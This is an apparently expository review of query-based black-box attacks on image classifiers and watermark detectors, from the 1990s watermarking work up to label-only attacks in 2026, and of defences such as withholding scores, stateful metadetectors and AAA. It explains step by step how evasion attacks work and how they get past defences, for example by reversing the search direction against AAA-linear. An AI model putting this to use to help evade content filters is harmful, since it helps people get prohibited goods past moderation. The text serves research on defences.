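# Defences against oracle attacks on machine-learning models, and how they hold up against current query-based attacks

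## What an oracle attack is and where the idea came from

In an oracle attack, the attacker learns about a system by sending it inputs and reading the answers, without seeing inside it. Against a machine-learning model, the attacker uses the answers either to build an input that fools the model or to make a copy of it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a query-based black-box attack. The older name comes from security engineering. Designers of digital watermarks studied such attacks, and ways to stop them, in the 1990s and 2000s. Many of their defences have since reappeared in machine learning, but the attacks have changed too, so it is unclear which defences still apply.

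An online marketplace might run every uploaded photograph through an image classifier and reject pictures of knives. A knife seller cannot see the classifier's parameters or training data, but she can upload a photograph, read the result, alter a few pixels and upload it again. If the classifier eventually labels the picture "spoon" when any buyer would still recognise a knife, she has made an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it.

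How hard this is depends a good deal on what the service returns. Suppose it returns its confidence for each class, 0.91 for "knife" and 0.06 for "spoon", and a small edit lowers the first number to 0.89. The label is the same, but the attacker now knows that the edit helped. An attack that uses these numbers is called a score-based attack. If the service returns only the word "knife", she learns nothing until an edit flips the label. An attack that works from labels alone is called a label-only attack (papers also use "decision-based" and "hard-label"). The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible images where the label changes, and each answer in a label-only attack reveals only which side of it an image lies on.

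She also chooses each query after reading the last answer, so she can learn more from each one-bit answer. Given one picture labelled "knife" and another labelled "spoon", she can test the halfway blend, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the change of label, and so on. Twenty such queries locate a point where the label changes to within about a millionth of the distance between the two pictures. A thousand random pictures sent in one batch would reveal far less about that point. But her queries are also easier to detect, because honest customers rarely send twenty blends of the same two photographs.

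Fooling the classifier is called evasion. The other goal is model extraction, which means using queries to copy a model or recover its parameters. An attacker might want the copy so that she can avoid paying for the service. Or she might want it as a substitute model, one trained to imitate the target, which she can attack offline with full access and no one watching. Using the resulting picture on the real service is called a transfer attack. Extraction can therefore be a first step towards evasion, and a defence that only counts suspicious uploads of the final picture may come too late.

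### From ciphers to copy protection

In general security, an oracle is any part of a system that gives attackers a go or no-go signal about how close they are. In a padding oracle attack, a standard example, a server decrypts a message and returns an error if the filler at the end has the wrong form. The attacker alters the encrypted text byte by byte, watches for the error, and works out the plain text without the key. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. A small statistical correlation with the right answer is often enough for an automated search, so making a model's answers noisy may not protect it.

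A digital watermark is a faint pattern that the owner of an image, song or film adds to the signal. In the simplest schemes, the detector multiplies the image by the pattern pixel by pixel, sums the products, and returns yes if the sum passes a threshold. In a copy-protection scheme, the detector sits inside a player or recorder, which blocks improper use of marked material. Anyone who buys the device can use the detector as an oracle, editing a marked image and rerunning the detector until it returns no. *Forgotten Siblings*, a 2018 comparison of watermarking and machine learning by Quiring, Arp and Rieck, credits this scenario to a 1997 paper by Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz. It notes that the difficulty is removing the mark while keeping the picture, since destroying both is trivial.

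*Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, by Miller, describes two conflicting requirements for a watermark designer, which are that the public must be able to detect the marks but not remove them. Some designers had hoped to meet both by giving the embedder and the detector different keys, but Miller concluded that different keys are neither sufficient nor necessary. One likely reason they are not sufficient is that hiding the embedding key does not, by itself, stop a customer from running the detector as often as she likes.

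A 2006 ranking of copy-protection designs on the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker reflects the same worry. In the stronger design, the owner marks every released copy and then looks for the mark in broadcasts and downloads. A design in which consumer devices check for the mark ranks well below it, because it is open to reverse engineering and oracle attacks. Keeping the detector out of the public's hands is, in effect, the first defence against an oracle attack. An online classifier cannot use this defence, because it has to answer users' queries to be a service.

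The Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest brought the attack closer to its modern form. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) reports that contestants had three months to defeat an unknown watermark, with three marked images and online access to a detector. The three researchers' entry removed the mark in the first phase with the best average image quality. The rules also limited damage to the images by requiring a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, according to Westfeld (2006), who attacked the same system. For an image with 256 grey levels, this ratio is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel, so 30 decibels allows a typical change of about eight grey levels. Most label-only attacks on classifiers today work under the same conditions, with a remote system, a yes-or-no output and a cap on distortion.

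The meaning of "oracle attack" is less settled in machine learning. In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) used the term more broadly than watermarking researchers did, to include model extraction, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). But they listed evasion separately, which excluded the original oracle attack, editing an image until a detector fails. Their glossary had a looser definition, covering any attack in which the adversary crafts inputs and receives outputs in order to learn about the model and "craft better attacks", which seems to include evasion.

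NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new taxonomy. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has no glossary entry for "oracle attack". It describes an attacker with "query access", divides black-box evasion into score-based and decision-based attacks, and classifies extraction as a privacy attack. The attacks are the same, but searching the recent literature for the old name will miss much of the work on them.

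### One problem in two fields

Quiring, Arp and Rieck argued that the two communities had been working on the same problem without noticing. Both an image and a list of features are vectors, points in a space with many dimensions. A classifier with two classes is a function *f* that assigns each point to one side or the other, and a watermark detector is a function *g* that does likewise, with "marked" and "unmarked" as the sides. Evasion starts from an input *x* and looks for the smallest change *t* that produces the wanted label *y\**:

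minimise *d*(*t*) subject to *f*(*x* + *t*) = *y\**

Here *d*(*t*) measures the size of the change. Watermark removal starts from a marked image *x̃* and looks for the smallest change that produces the output "no mark", written *y⁻*:

minimise *d*(*t*) subject to *g*(*x̃* + *t*) = *y⁻*

These are the same optimisation problem. Having more than two classes makes no difference in principle, because the attacker still has to cross one boundary into one target region. If an attack uses only outputs, a program written to query *g* can query *f* instead. Quiring and colleagues say that the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006, which estimates the slope and curvature of a detector's boundary from yes-or-no outputs, applies directly to classifiers.

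They also match extraction with watermark estimation. The extractor wants a copy *f̂* that disagrees with *f* on as small a share of inputs as possible. The watermark attacker wants the same for *g*. If she succeeds, she can remove the mark from other images too, or forge it onto images that never carried it.

What the match does not settle is the price. Consider the simple correlation detector, which returns yes when the correlation ⟨*x*, *w*⟩ of an image with the secret pattern *w* exceeds a threshold *τ*. If one measures change by ordinary Euclidean length, the shortest way to the boundary is a step straight along the pattern:

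*t* = −[(⟨*x̃*, *w*⟩ − *τ*) / ‖*w*‖²] · *w*

The attacker does not know *w*, but it is one fixed direction, so once she has estimated it she can reuse it on every image with the same mark. A neural network's boundary is curved, and the shortest way across it generally differs from one image to the next. So although the equations guarantee that a watermark attack makes sense against a classifier, it may take more effort there, and a defence that made it harder in one field may not do so in the other.

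Quiring and colleagues concede several differences between watermarking and machine learning. A watermark designer may put the boundary almost anywhere, so long as the mark remains detectable, whereas a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. Watermarking defences that replace the boundary with a completely new one may therefore not carry over to classifiers. The white-box setting, in which the attacker knows a model's internals, has no useful counterpart in watermarking, because an attacker who knows the watermark or has the original image has already succeeded. Each field also has its own attacks. Averaging many images with the same mark can expose the watermark pattern, while poisoning, where the attacker corrupts training data, requires a system that learns.

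### The families of defence

Quiring and colleagues sort the defences into three families: randomness, complexity and stateful analysis. They tested a watermarking defence on decision trees, and one machine-learning attack and one machine-learning defence on watermarks.

A defender can use randomness to make the detector's answers harder to interpret. One way is to build several detectors, each from a random subset of the pixels, and return a combined verdict such as the median; people had proposed much the same for classifiers, with random subsets of features. Another is to return arbitrary answers in a zone around the boundary. Watermark researchers had already found a way around both. Even if single answers are random, the detector returns yes with some fixed probability *p* along a certain surface, and an attacker can use this "p-boundary" in place of the real one. Finding it takes repeated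 queries, so randomness increases the number of queries an attacker needs but still leaves a boundary to attack.

The second family changes the boundary itself. A designer can replace a smooth boundary with a fractal one that follows roughly the same course, so that no finite set of known points determines its shape, or cut small indents into it, called snake traps, to catch attacks that move along it. Work on machine learning contributed the idea of fitting the model tightly around plausible data, so that the strange-looking inputs many attacks rely on no longer produce useful outputs. The difference over training data affects this family most. Quiring and colleagues think that fractal edges and snake traps can transfer because they keep the course of the old boundary, but they warn that a very fine-grained boundary may open up new attacks.

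A stateful defence stores past queries and judges each new one against them, without changing the decision boundary. Watermark researchers call the component that does this a metadetector. It runs beside the ordinary detector and examines the latest query together with the preceding ones for signs of a search, such as too many queries close to the boundary or a series of points along a line. If it finds none, the system returns the true answer; otherwise it can mislead the sender or cut off access. According to *Forgotten Siblings*, nobody had yet examined this approach for machine learning as of 2018. Its one precondition is that the attacker does not control the system. A classifier on a company's own servers meets this condition rather well, so the defence may suit it better than a watermark detector in a media player, which an attacker may be able to reset or replace.

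Another defence is to restrict the output to rounded scores or the top label alone. In *Fraternal Twins*, an earlier version of their argument, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) separated attacks by what the system returns. An attacker who gets a numerical output can follow the falling score towards the boundary, while one who gets a binary output has to search along lines for the crossing point or train a substitute model. Many watermark attackers had succeeded with only binary outputs, so there was early reason to doubt that hiding scores would be enough. Still, Tabassi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that gradient-free evasion attacks typically need confidence values to be effective. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were listing a series of attacks that use labels alone.

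According to Quiring and colleagues, the watermarking field broadly concluded that noisy outputs and complicated boundaries "mitigate, but do not prevent" attacks, and moved on to stateful defences. This is a reason to expect the same in machine learning, but it doesn't prove it, because the boundaries arise very differently in the two fields.

### What it takes for a defence to hold

Almost any of these defences will stop an attack written before the defence existed, so a defence should count only if it holds up against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. This standard is strict because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues,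 who got around thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to them.

An attacker can know how a defence works without knowing everything about the system. The knife seller may know that the marketplace compares each upload with earlier ones, and even how it measures similarity, but not the classifier's parameters, the random numbers or the stored queries. Cryptographers likewise assume that the enemy knows a cipher's design but not its key. An adaptive attack can also be simple and obvious. In their decision-tree experiment, Quiring and colleagues had the attacker hide her probes among harmless cover queries.

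A few numbers then show whether a defence has held, but each is easy to misread alone. The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can afford. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. A defence that multiplies this number by forty is useful if the service charges a dollar per query, but achieves very little if it charges a dollar per thousand.

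The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the attack succeeds within its query budget and distortion limit. The rate means little without both limits. If distortion were unlimited, anyone could change a classifier's label by turning the whole image grey. The same attack might also succeed on 40% of images with 200 queries and on 95% with 5,000, so a defence tested only at the lower budget would look far better than it is.

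Defenders measure the false-positive rate, the share of honest traffic that the defence wrongly flags as an attack. The rate can be counted per query or per sequence of queries from one user, and the two figures differ widely. Suppose a defence wrongly flags one honest query in a thousand, independently each time, and the service bans a customer at the first flag. About 63% of honest customers who send a thousand queries will lose their accounts, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The unit changes even within *Forgotten Siblings*, which counts false alarms per altered image in its watermark experiment and checks them per honest sequence in its decision-tree experiment.

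## How attackers turn a model's answers into an adversarial example

The attack on the correlation detector is the easiest to follow because the detector's boundary is flat. The attacker has a marked image and wants to find the secret pattern *w*. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues describe the most popular method, the sensitivity attack, in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*. The attacker changes one component of the image at a time and uses the detector's answers to work out which way the boundary faces.

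She begins by spoiling the image, for example by fading it towards plain grey, until the detector returns no. A binary search between the marked image and the spoiled one gives her a point *b* on the boundary. Now she adds a small amount *δ* to pixel *i* of *b*. If the pattern is positive at that pixel, the correlation rises and the detector returns yes again, so she has to fade the image a little further to get back to the boundary. If the pattern is negative there, she can fade it a little less. Write *r* for the direction of the fade and *sᵢ* for the extra distance, which she measures with another binary search. Setting the correlation back to the threshold *τ* gives

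*sᵢ* = *δ* · *wᵢ* / |⟨*r*, *w*⟩|

The denominator is the same for every pixel, so once she has measured all the distances, she knows the whole pattern apart from a scale factor and can remove the mark.

Ten answers in a binary search locate the crossing to 1/1,024 of the line's length. A 256 by 256 greyscale image has 65,536 pixels, so ten queries per pixel makes 655,360. A 512 by 512 image needs about 2.6 million. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) reports that, for a wide class of detectors, the number of detector calls generally grows in proportion to the size of the signal. A limit on queries is therefore a real obstacle to this attack. According to Quiring and colleagues, the second BOWS contest opened with a limit of 30 detector calls a day. At that rate, 655,360 queries would take about sixty years.

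The attack would be easy to recognise in a query log, which would contain tens of thousands of short binary searches, all in the same direction, each starting from a copy of *b* with one pixel changed. Most of the queries would also be very close to the boundary. The *k*-th query of a binary search is within 1/2ᵏ of the line's length from the crossing, so the last five queries of a ten-query search are all within 1/64 of that length.

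### Curved boundaries

A flat boundary has the same orientation everywhere, so one set of measurements is enough. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) dropped the assumption of flatness and presented its method as needing no knowledge of the detection function. For any direction *s*, *h*(*s*) is that direction stretched or shrunk until the marked image plus *h*(*s*) lies exactly on the boundary. The attacker finds the right length by binary search. Since every candidate then lies on the boundary, she can use ordinary numerical methods to look for the direction with the shortest *h*(*s*).

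Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, describe the version they ran on the contest images. The attacker scales a faint random pattern to the boundary and records its squared length, then changes one component by 0.001, scales the result to the boundary and records the squared length again. The difference between the two, divided by 0.001, is one component of the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the distortion changes with each pixel. After measuring the slopes, the attacker steps downhill, cutting the step by 30% at a time until the distortion falls, and repeats the process from the new point. The full method is called "Newton" because it also uses the boundary's curvature, which they left out to save computation.

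One round on the three images gave 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 decibels, against an average of 39.2 for the winners of the contest's first phase. The comparison favours the attack, because Comesaña and Pérez-González had already found the secret key in a nine-day exhaustive search and could query a copy of the detector on their own computers without limit. The attack also stopped working on two of the three images when they captured the attacked images from the PDF of their paper. The detector found the mark again, probably because the capture blurred the images and removed more of the attack than of the mark.

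The attack also worked without the whole gradient, which mattered more for later attacks. A small enough step helps as long as it points even slightly downhill, so the attacker can measure some of the slopes and set the rest to zero. With 4,096 of the 262,144 components measured, all three images came out above 40 decibels. Comesaña and Pérez-González also describe a variant by John Earl that reached 35 to 38 decibels with slightly more than 1,500 detector calls. Learning the pattern exactly therefore takes 655,000 queries, but an attacker who only wants to remove it can use far fewer.

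The log still consists of binary searches that end at the boundary, but they now run along rays from the marked image. Each round uses a new bundle of rays that point in almost the same direction.

### Following the score

In the Newton attack, the attacker needs a binary search to measure each slope, because the detector returns only yes or no. A service that returns confidence scores gives her a number with every query. If a correlation detector returned the correlation itself, she could recover the entire pattern with 65,537 queries, one for the starting image and one for each pixel.

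Score-based attackers usually work with the margin loss *f*(*x*), the top class's score minus the runner-up's. A picture that scores 0.91 for "knife" and 0.06 for "spoon" has a margin of 0.85, and the label changes when the lead of "knife" falls below zero. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe two common ways of getting it there. One is to estimate the gradient of the margin. The attacker draws *m* random patterns *u*₁, …, *uₘ*, adds each of them faintly to the picture, and computes

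*ĝ* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ [(*f*(*x* + *μuᵢ*) − *f*(*x*)) / *μ*] · *uᵢ*

where *μ* is a small number. The term in square brackets is a finite difference, and it measures how fast the margin changes along one pattern. Patterns that raise the margin get a positive weight and patterns that lower it a negative one, so the average points roughly uphill. She takes a step the other way, trims the result back to the distortion limit, and repeats. A round costs *m* + 1 queries.

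The estimate is very rough. When *m* is far smaller than the number of dimensions *d*, the cosine of the angle between *ĝ* and the true gradient is about √(*m*/*d*). A typical input from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so *d* is 150,528. With 100 patterns, the cosine is about 0.026, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The estimate still works for the same reason that 4,096 slopes were enough on the watermark.

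The other approach is random search, which uses no gradient. The attacker proposes a change, sends the changed picture to the model, and keeps the change if *f* has fallen. Otherwise she tries another. In Square Attack, the best-known example, each change is a square patch at a random position. Each attempt takes one query, and the attacker uses only the sign of the change in the margin. A defence that makes the scores less precise therefore may not hinder her, as long as the scores still put better and worse pictures in the right order.

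*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trace of a gradient-estimating attack as a pattern of "spread" and "advance". The log has a cluster of noisy copies around one picture, then another around a slightly different picture, and so on. Random search leaves a chain, in which each query is the last accepted picture plus a patch. In both cases the queries are close copies of one another, because nearly every one stays within the distortion limit *R* of the original, so no two can be much more than 2*R* apart.

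Few of a score-based attacker's queries have to be near the decision boundary. In the knife example, the attack starts with a margin of 0.85 and stops once the margin drops below zero, so only the last queries come close. The attacker also doesn't need to search along lines, although Li and colleagues note that many attacks use binary search to choose the step size.

### Working from labels alone

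Label-only attacks have to search the narrow region around the boundary, because the label rarely changes anywhere else, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, a December 2025 paper on a faster label-only attack. Most therefore start with something the model already misclassifies, such as the original with heavy noise added or a photograph of something else, and bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

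Boundary Attack, one of the earliest on neural networks, does this by a random walk. It proposes a random sideways step followed by a small step towards the original, and keeps the move if the label is still wrong. Craver and colleagues had used a similar rule on a watermark detector in 2007. They repeatedly added random noise to an image, keeping each addition only if the detector still returned yes, and called the result a noise snake. They wanted to learn the detector's settings rather than remove the watermark, and two snakes, about 1,000 queries in total, were enough to estimate its threshold. The walk is a slow way to make adversarial examples, though. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) report in *SurFree* that Boundary Attack needs around a million queries for one image.

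HopSkipJump replaced the walk with a repeated cycle. First, a binary search between the original and the current misclassified picture finds a point *x_b* on the boundary. Then the attacker sends *B* slightly perturbed copies of *x_b* and combines the labels:

*n̂* = (1/*B*) Σᵢ *φᵢuᵢ*

Here *φᵢ* is +1 if the copy perturbed by *uᵢ* is misclassified and −1 if it is not. The average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the misclassified region. She steps in that direction, away from the boundary, and the next binary search then finds a misclassified point closer to the original.

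At the boundary, an estimate built from single bits is only somewhat worse than one built from scores. If the boundary is locally flat and *B* is much smaller than *d*, the cosine between *n̂* and the true direction is about √(2/π) · √(*B*/*d*), or 80% of what the same number of exact scores would give. The label-only attacker can make up the difference with 57% more queries. Her main added difficulty is reaching the boundary and staying there, because a few steps away from it every copy returns the same label and the sum is only noise.

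Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the Blind Newton attack and point out that the watermarking literature already contained all its components: binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation there, and a reduced number of dimensions. The main difference is that the Newton attack runs a binary search for every probe, whereas HopSkipJump uses one label per probe, which gives a noisier estimate.

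Later attacks use fewer queries for the estimate, or none. SurFree tries random directions one at a time. For each, it tests points on a circle in the plane containing the original, the current boundary point and the new direction. The circle's diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. A point at angle *θ* from this diameter, measured at the original, is cos *θ* times as far from the original as the boundary point is, so a successful point at 20 degrees cuts the distortion by 6%. If the boundary is flat within the plane and one angle works, every smaller angle on the same side works too, so SurFree can find the largest one that works by binary search.

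Another group of attacks searches for the direction *v* from the original input with the smallest *g*(*v*), the distance at which the label first changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these methods. SignOpt tilts the direction in about 200 random ways and records only whether each tilt brings the boundary nearer or moves it further away. RayS uses only directions in which every pixel goes up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs of a large block of pixels, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. ADBA flips two blocks separately and compares the results at the same distance, so it doesn't have to measure exactly how far away the boundary is in either case.

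These attacks leave quite different traces in a query log. HopSkipJump alternates between a binary search along a line and a set of scattered probes. The number of probes grows with the square root of the round number, so an attack that starts with 100 probes sends 1,000 in its hundredth round, while the binary search takes perhaps fifteen queries. SurFree searches along arcs, so a defence that looks for straight lines may miss it. Ray searches are the most regular, since nearly every query is the original photograph plus some pattern at one of several strengths.

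### What the attacks cost now

According to Maho and colleagues, by 2020 the number of queries needed per image had fallen from hundreds of thousands to fewer than a thousand for score-based attacks, and from about a million to some thousands for label-only attacks. Label-only attacks now need far fewer. Liu and colleagues compared several attacks, including their own, DPAttack, on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They used 200 ImageNet pictures and let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives attack success rates at different query budgets.

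| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 5,000 queries, the median successful DPAttack run took 39 queries, but the mean was 180 because a minority of successful runs took hundreds of queries or more. A version with a fixed setting fooled the model on 37% of pictures within ten queries, but Liu and colleagues had chosen that setting because it did best on average across the budgets. The version in the table chooses its setting for each picture, which takes about 15 queries.

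HopSkipJump's low figures may be due more to the test than to the attack. The test caps the change to each pixel, which suits methods like RayS that move every pixel by the same amount. Liu and colleagues themselves say that attacks based on gradient estimates struggle under such a cap.

DPAttack is a ray search that starts in a much better direction, which it finds without using any queries. It cuts the photograph into small blocks, splits each block into spatial frequencies, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then generates noise with the same profile and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel. On average the boundary lies at a distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with about 0.36 for plain random noise, so the attack begins not far outside its limit of 0.05. It then flips whole runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign, which reduces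 the search from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs.

Liu and colleagues argue that the attack starts well because models are most sensitive at the frequencies where photographs vary most, but this explanation is less certain than the result itself. In the brightness channel, which matters most, the correlation between sensitivity and variation is 0.81 for one of their models, a vision transformer. For ResNet-50 it is only 0.03, yet the attack works well on that model too.

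Other targets gave similar results. Against a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, but reached 100% only with a budget of 40,000. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same limit on distortion. They succeeded on every test picture against Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% against Baidu and 75% against Tencent, averaging about 20 queries per success. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. At a dollar per thousand queries, 20 queries cost two cents, so no plausible price per query would deter a knife seller.

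The factor of tens of thousands overstates how much better the modern attacks are than the sensitivity attack, because the modern attacks have an easier job. Moving every pixel by 0.05, or 13 grey levels out of 255, gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 26 decibels, and the BOWS contest rejected pictures below 30. Any wrong label also counts as a success here. A seller who needs the label "spoon" faces a harder problem, and researchers are still publishing attacks for that case, such as *GuidedRay* (2026). Still, much of the saving is real, and it comes from giving up on an exact gradient, searching fewer dimensions and starting closer to the boundary. Watermark attackers could already do the first two. Comesaña and Pérez-González noted that anyone who guessed which 12 of 64 frequencies carried the BOWS mark could attack more than five times faster.

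An attacker can also start from a substitute model. The 2025 ray-search paper includes a version of its attack guided by such a model, and reports that the attack needs fewer queries than 13 earlier methods.

### Three habits in the query log

Tondi and colleagues observed that oracle attacks make many queries close to the boundary and that "virtually all oracle attacks perform line searches". Li and colleagues, writing about neural networks, add that attack queries resemble one another far more than legitimate queries do. A Newton attack from 2006 and a ray search from 2026 both show all three patterns.

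The queries are similar because the attacker wants a near copy of one particular picture. They cluster at the boundary because she learns the most from a label where she is least able to predict it. They fall along lines because this reduces a search in 150,000 dimensions to one dimension, where each answer can halve the remaining range.

These patterns are not equally reliable signs of an attack. Every family of attacks sends similar queries, but an attacker who knows that the service compares queries can try to disguise the similarity. Queries close to the decision boundary are typical of label-only attacks but are little help in detecting the early part of a score-based attack. Queries along straight lines make up most of a ray search and a shrinking share of a HopSkipJump attack, and a random search may contain none. Short attacks also provide few queries in which to detect any pattern.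 If half of all attacks succeed within about 40 queries, a defence that needs hundreds of queries to recognise a pattern will usually be too late.

| Attack family | Information needed | Trace left in the query log |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity attack | Yes or no | Thousands of binary searches in one direction, from copies that differ in one pixel; most queries near the boundary |
| Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack | Yes or no | Binary searches along bundles of nearly parallel rays from the marked image; most queries near the boundary |
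| Gradient estimation | Scores | Clusters of noisy copies around a picture that moves a little each round; near the boundary only towards the end |
| Random search (Square Attack) | Scores, but only whether the margin fell | A chain of near copies, each with one new patch; near the boundary only towards the end |
| Boundary walk (Boundary Attack) | Label | A long chain of small random steps that stays close to the boundary |
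| HopSkipJump | Label | A binary search along a line, then a growing cloud of copies around a boundary point, repeated |
| SurFree | Label | Short searches along arcs, each ending at the boundary |
| Ray search (SignOpt, RayS, ADBA, DPAttack) | Label | One photograph plus various patterns at several strengths; many queries near the boundary and on lines from the original |

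## Withholding or altering the scores a model returns

The simplest defence against a score-based attack is to withhold some or all of the score information. A service can return only the label, only the top few classes, or scores rounded to one or two decimal places. Language-model services similarly withhold token probabilities. A service can also alter the scores so that the label stays right but the scores mislead an attacker searching for inputs that lower them. Some defences do this with random noise, but the ones below are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer.

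### Returning less

Returning only the top few classes and their scores hides little from an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because the margin loss needs only the top two scores. Even if the model returns only the top class, she can still search for changes that lower its score, provided the score is included. The restriction is more of an obstacle to an attacker who needs a particular wrong label, such as a seller who wants a knife labelled "spoon", because she can't track the score of a class that isn't returned.

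Rounding hides more. If the marketplace rounds to one decimal place, the service returns 0.9 both before and after an edit that lowers the "knife" score from 0.91 to 0.89. If the model is very confident, the attacker may get no signal at first even with two decimal places, because a score of 0.9997 is returned as 1.00 until it drops below 0.995. But the surface where the returned score changes from 0.9 to 0.8 is a boundary much like the one between two labels. The attacker can find it by binary search and estimate its direction from yes-or-no answers, as in a label-only attack. Rounding therefore gives her extra boundaries to use, and she reaches them before the boundary between labels.

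Returning only the label leaves no slope for an attacker to follow. Watermark researchers had already tried a strict form of this defence. Tondi and colleagues describe zero-knowledge detectors, which reveal nothing about the watermark beyond the yes-or-no decision, and note that the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack still succeeds against them.

Withholding scores can therefore make attacks harder but cannot prevent them. In 2022 it still made them much harder. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a label-only attack called RamBo and the score-based Square Attack against the same undefended classifier, with 2,500 queries per picture. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the Euclidean length of the change limited to 1.5, the classifier still got 94.1% of pictures right under RamBo but only 0.3% under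 Square Attack. RamBo did well only at larger limits, cutting accuracy to 10.4% at 2.5.

The gap in queries between score-based and label-only attacks now looks much smaller, at least when the limit applies to each pixel separately. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) report that the score-based Square Attack succeeded on 100% of ImageNet pictures against an undefended ResNet-50, using an average of 74 queries, when each pixel value could change by up to 0.05. Under the same limit and on the same kind of network, the label-only DPAttack also reached 100%, with an average of 180 queries. The two tests used different samples of pictures, so the comparison is rough. Still, Dashtbani and colleagues justify their focus on score-based attacks by saying that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, which is no longer true in general.

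Hiding the scores may also help other defences work. *Closing the Gap* (2023) proposes one that depends on how confidently the model classifies each input. Query-based attacks have to explore low-confidence regions, while most honest inputs get fairly high confidence. An attacker who can't see the scores finds it harder to avoid the regions where the model is unsure.

A defence that alters the scores but never the label can't make a service harder to fool than it would be if it returned only labels, because an attacker can ignore the scores. At best, the defence gives honest users some scores without making the attacker's job any easier, and it should be judged on whether it does that.

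### Reversing the slope

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence proposed by Chen and colleagues, makes an attacker's progress look like failure. It works on logits, the raw class scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. The margin is the gap between the top two logits. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still calculate it, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. With two classes, a margin of 8 means a confidence of 99.97%, and a margin of zero is a tie.

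The linear version, AAA-linear, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length *τ* and reverses each one end to end. When the true margin is *L*, the target for the displayed margin is

*D*(*L*) = 2⌊*L*/*τ*⌋*τ* + *τ* − *L*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Suppose *τ* is 6, so that margins from 6 to 12 form one interval. A true margin of 8 appears as 12 + 6 − 8 = 10, and a true margin of 7 appears as 11. An attacker who has just reduced the margin from 8 to 7 sees it rise from 10 to 11 and discards the edit. If another edit makes things worse and raises the true margin to 9, she sees it fall to 9 and keeps it.

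AAA then adjusts the logits to bring the displayed margin close to this target and the top class's probability close to a calibrated value, one that matches how often the model is right. The adjustment takes 100 small steps, which raised the time per picture from about 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' test. Against the ordinary Square Attack, with 2,500 queries and changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255, AAA raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.09% to 80.6%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 grey levels, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 62.5%.

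But an attacker can learn as much from a slope that always points the wrong way as from one that always points the right way. Suppose she switches to keeping edits that raise the displayed margin. As she lowers the true margin from 8 to 7 and then to 6.1, the displayed margin rises from 10 to 11 and then to 11.9. The next improvement, to a true margin of 5.9, falls in the interval below and is displayed as 0.1, so she rejects it and gets stuck. She then goes back to keeping edits that lower the displayed margin, and accepts the edit to 5.9. After switching once more, she can follow the displayed margin up from 0.1 towards 6 as the true margin falls to zero and the label changes.

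According to *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), reviewers' comments revealed this flaw. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy under a 100-query attack fell from 81.4% to 57.3% when the attacker searched in the opposite direction. They responded with AAA-sine, which adds a wave to the true margin so that the displayed margin moves in the wrong direction over some ranges and the right direction over others. With an interval of 6 and their usual settings, a fall in the true margin from 10 to 8 appears as a rise from 6.4 to 11.6, but a fall from 7.7 to 6 still appears as a fall. With AAA-sine, accuracy in the same test stayed above 76% whether the attacker searched in the opposite direction or in both directions.

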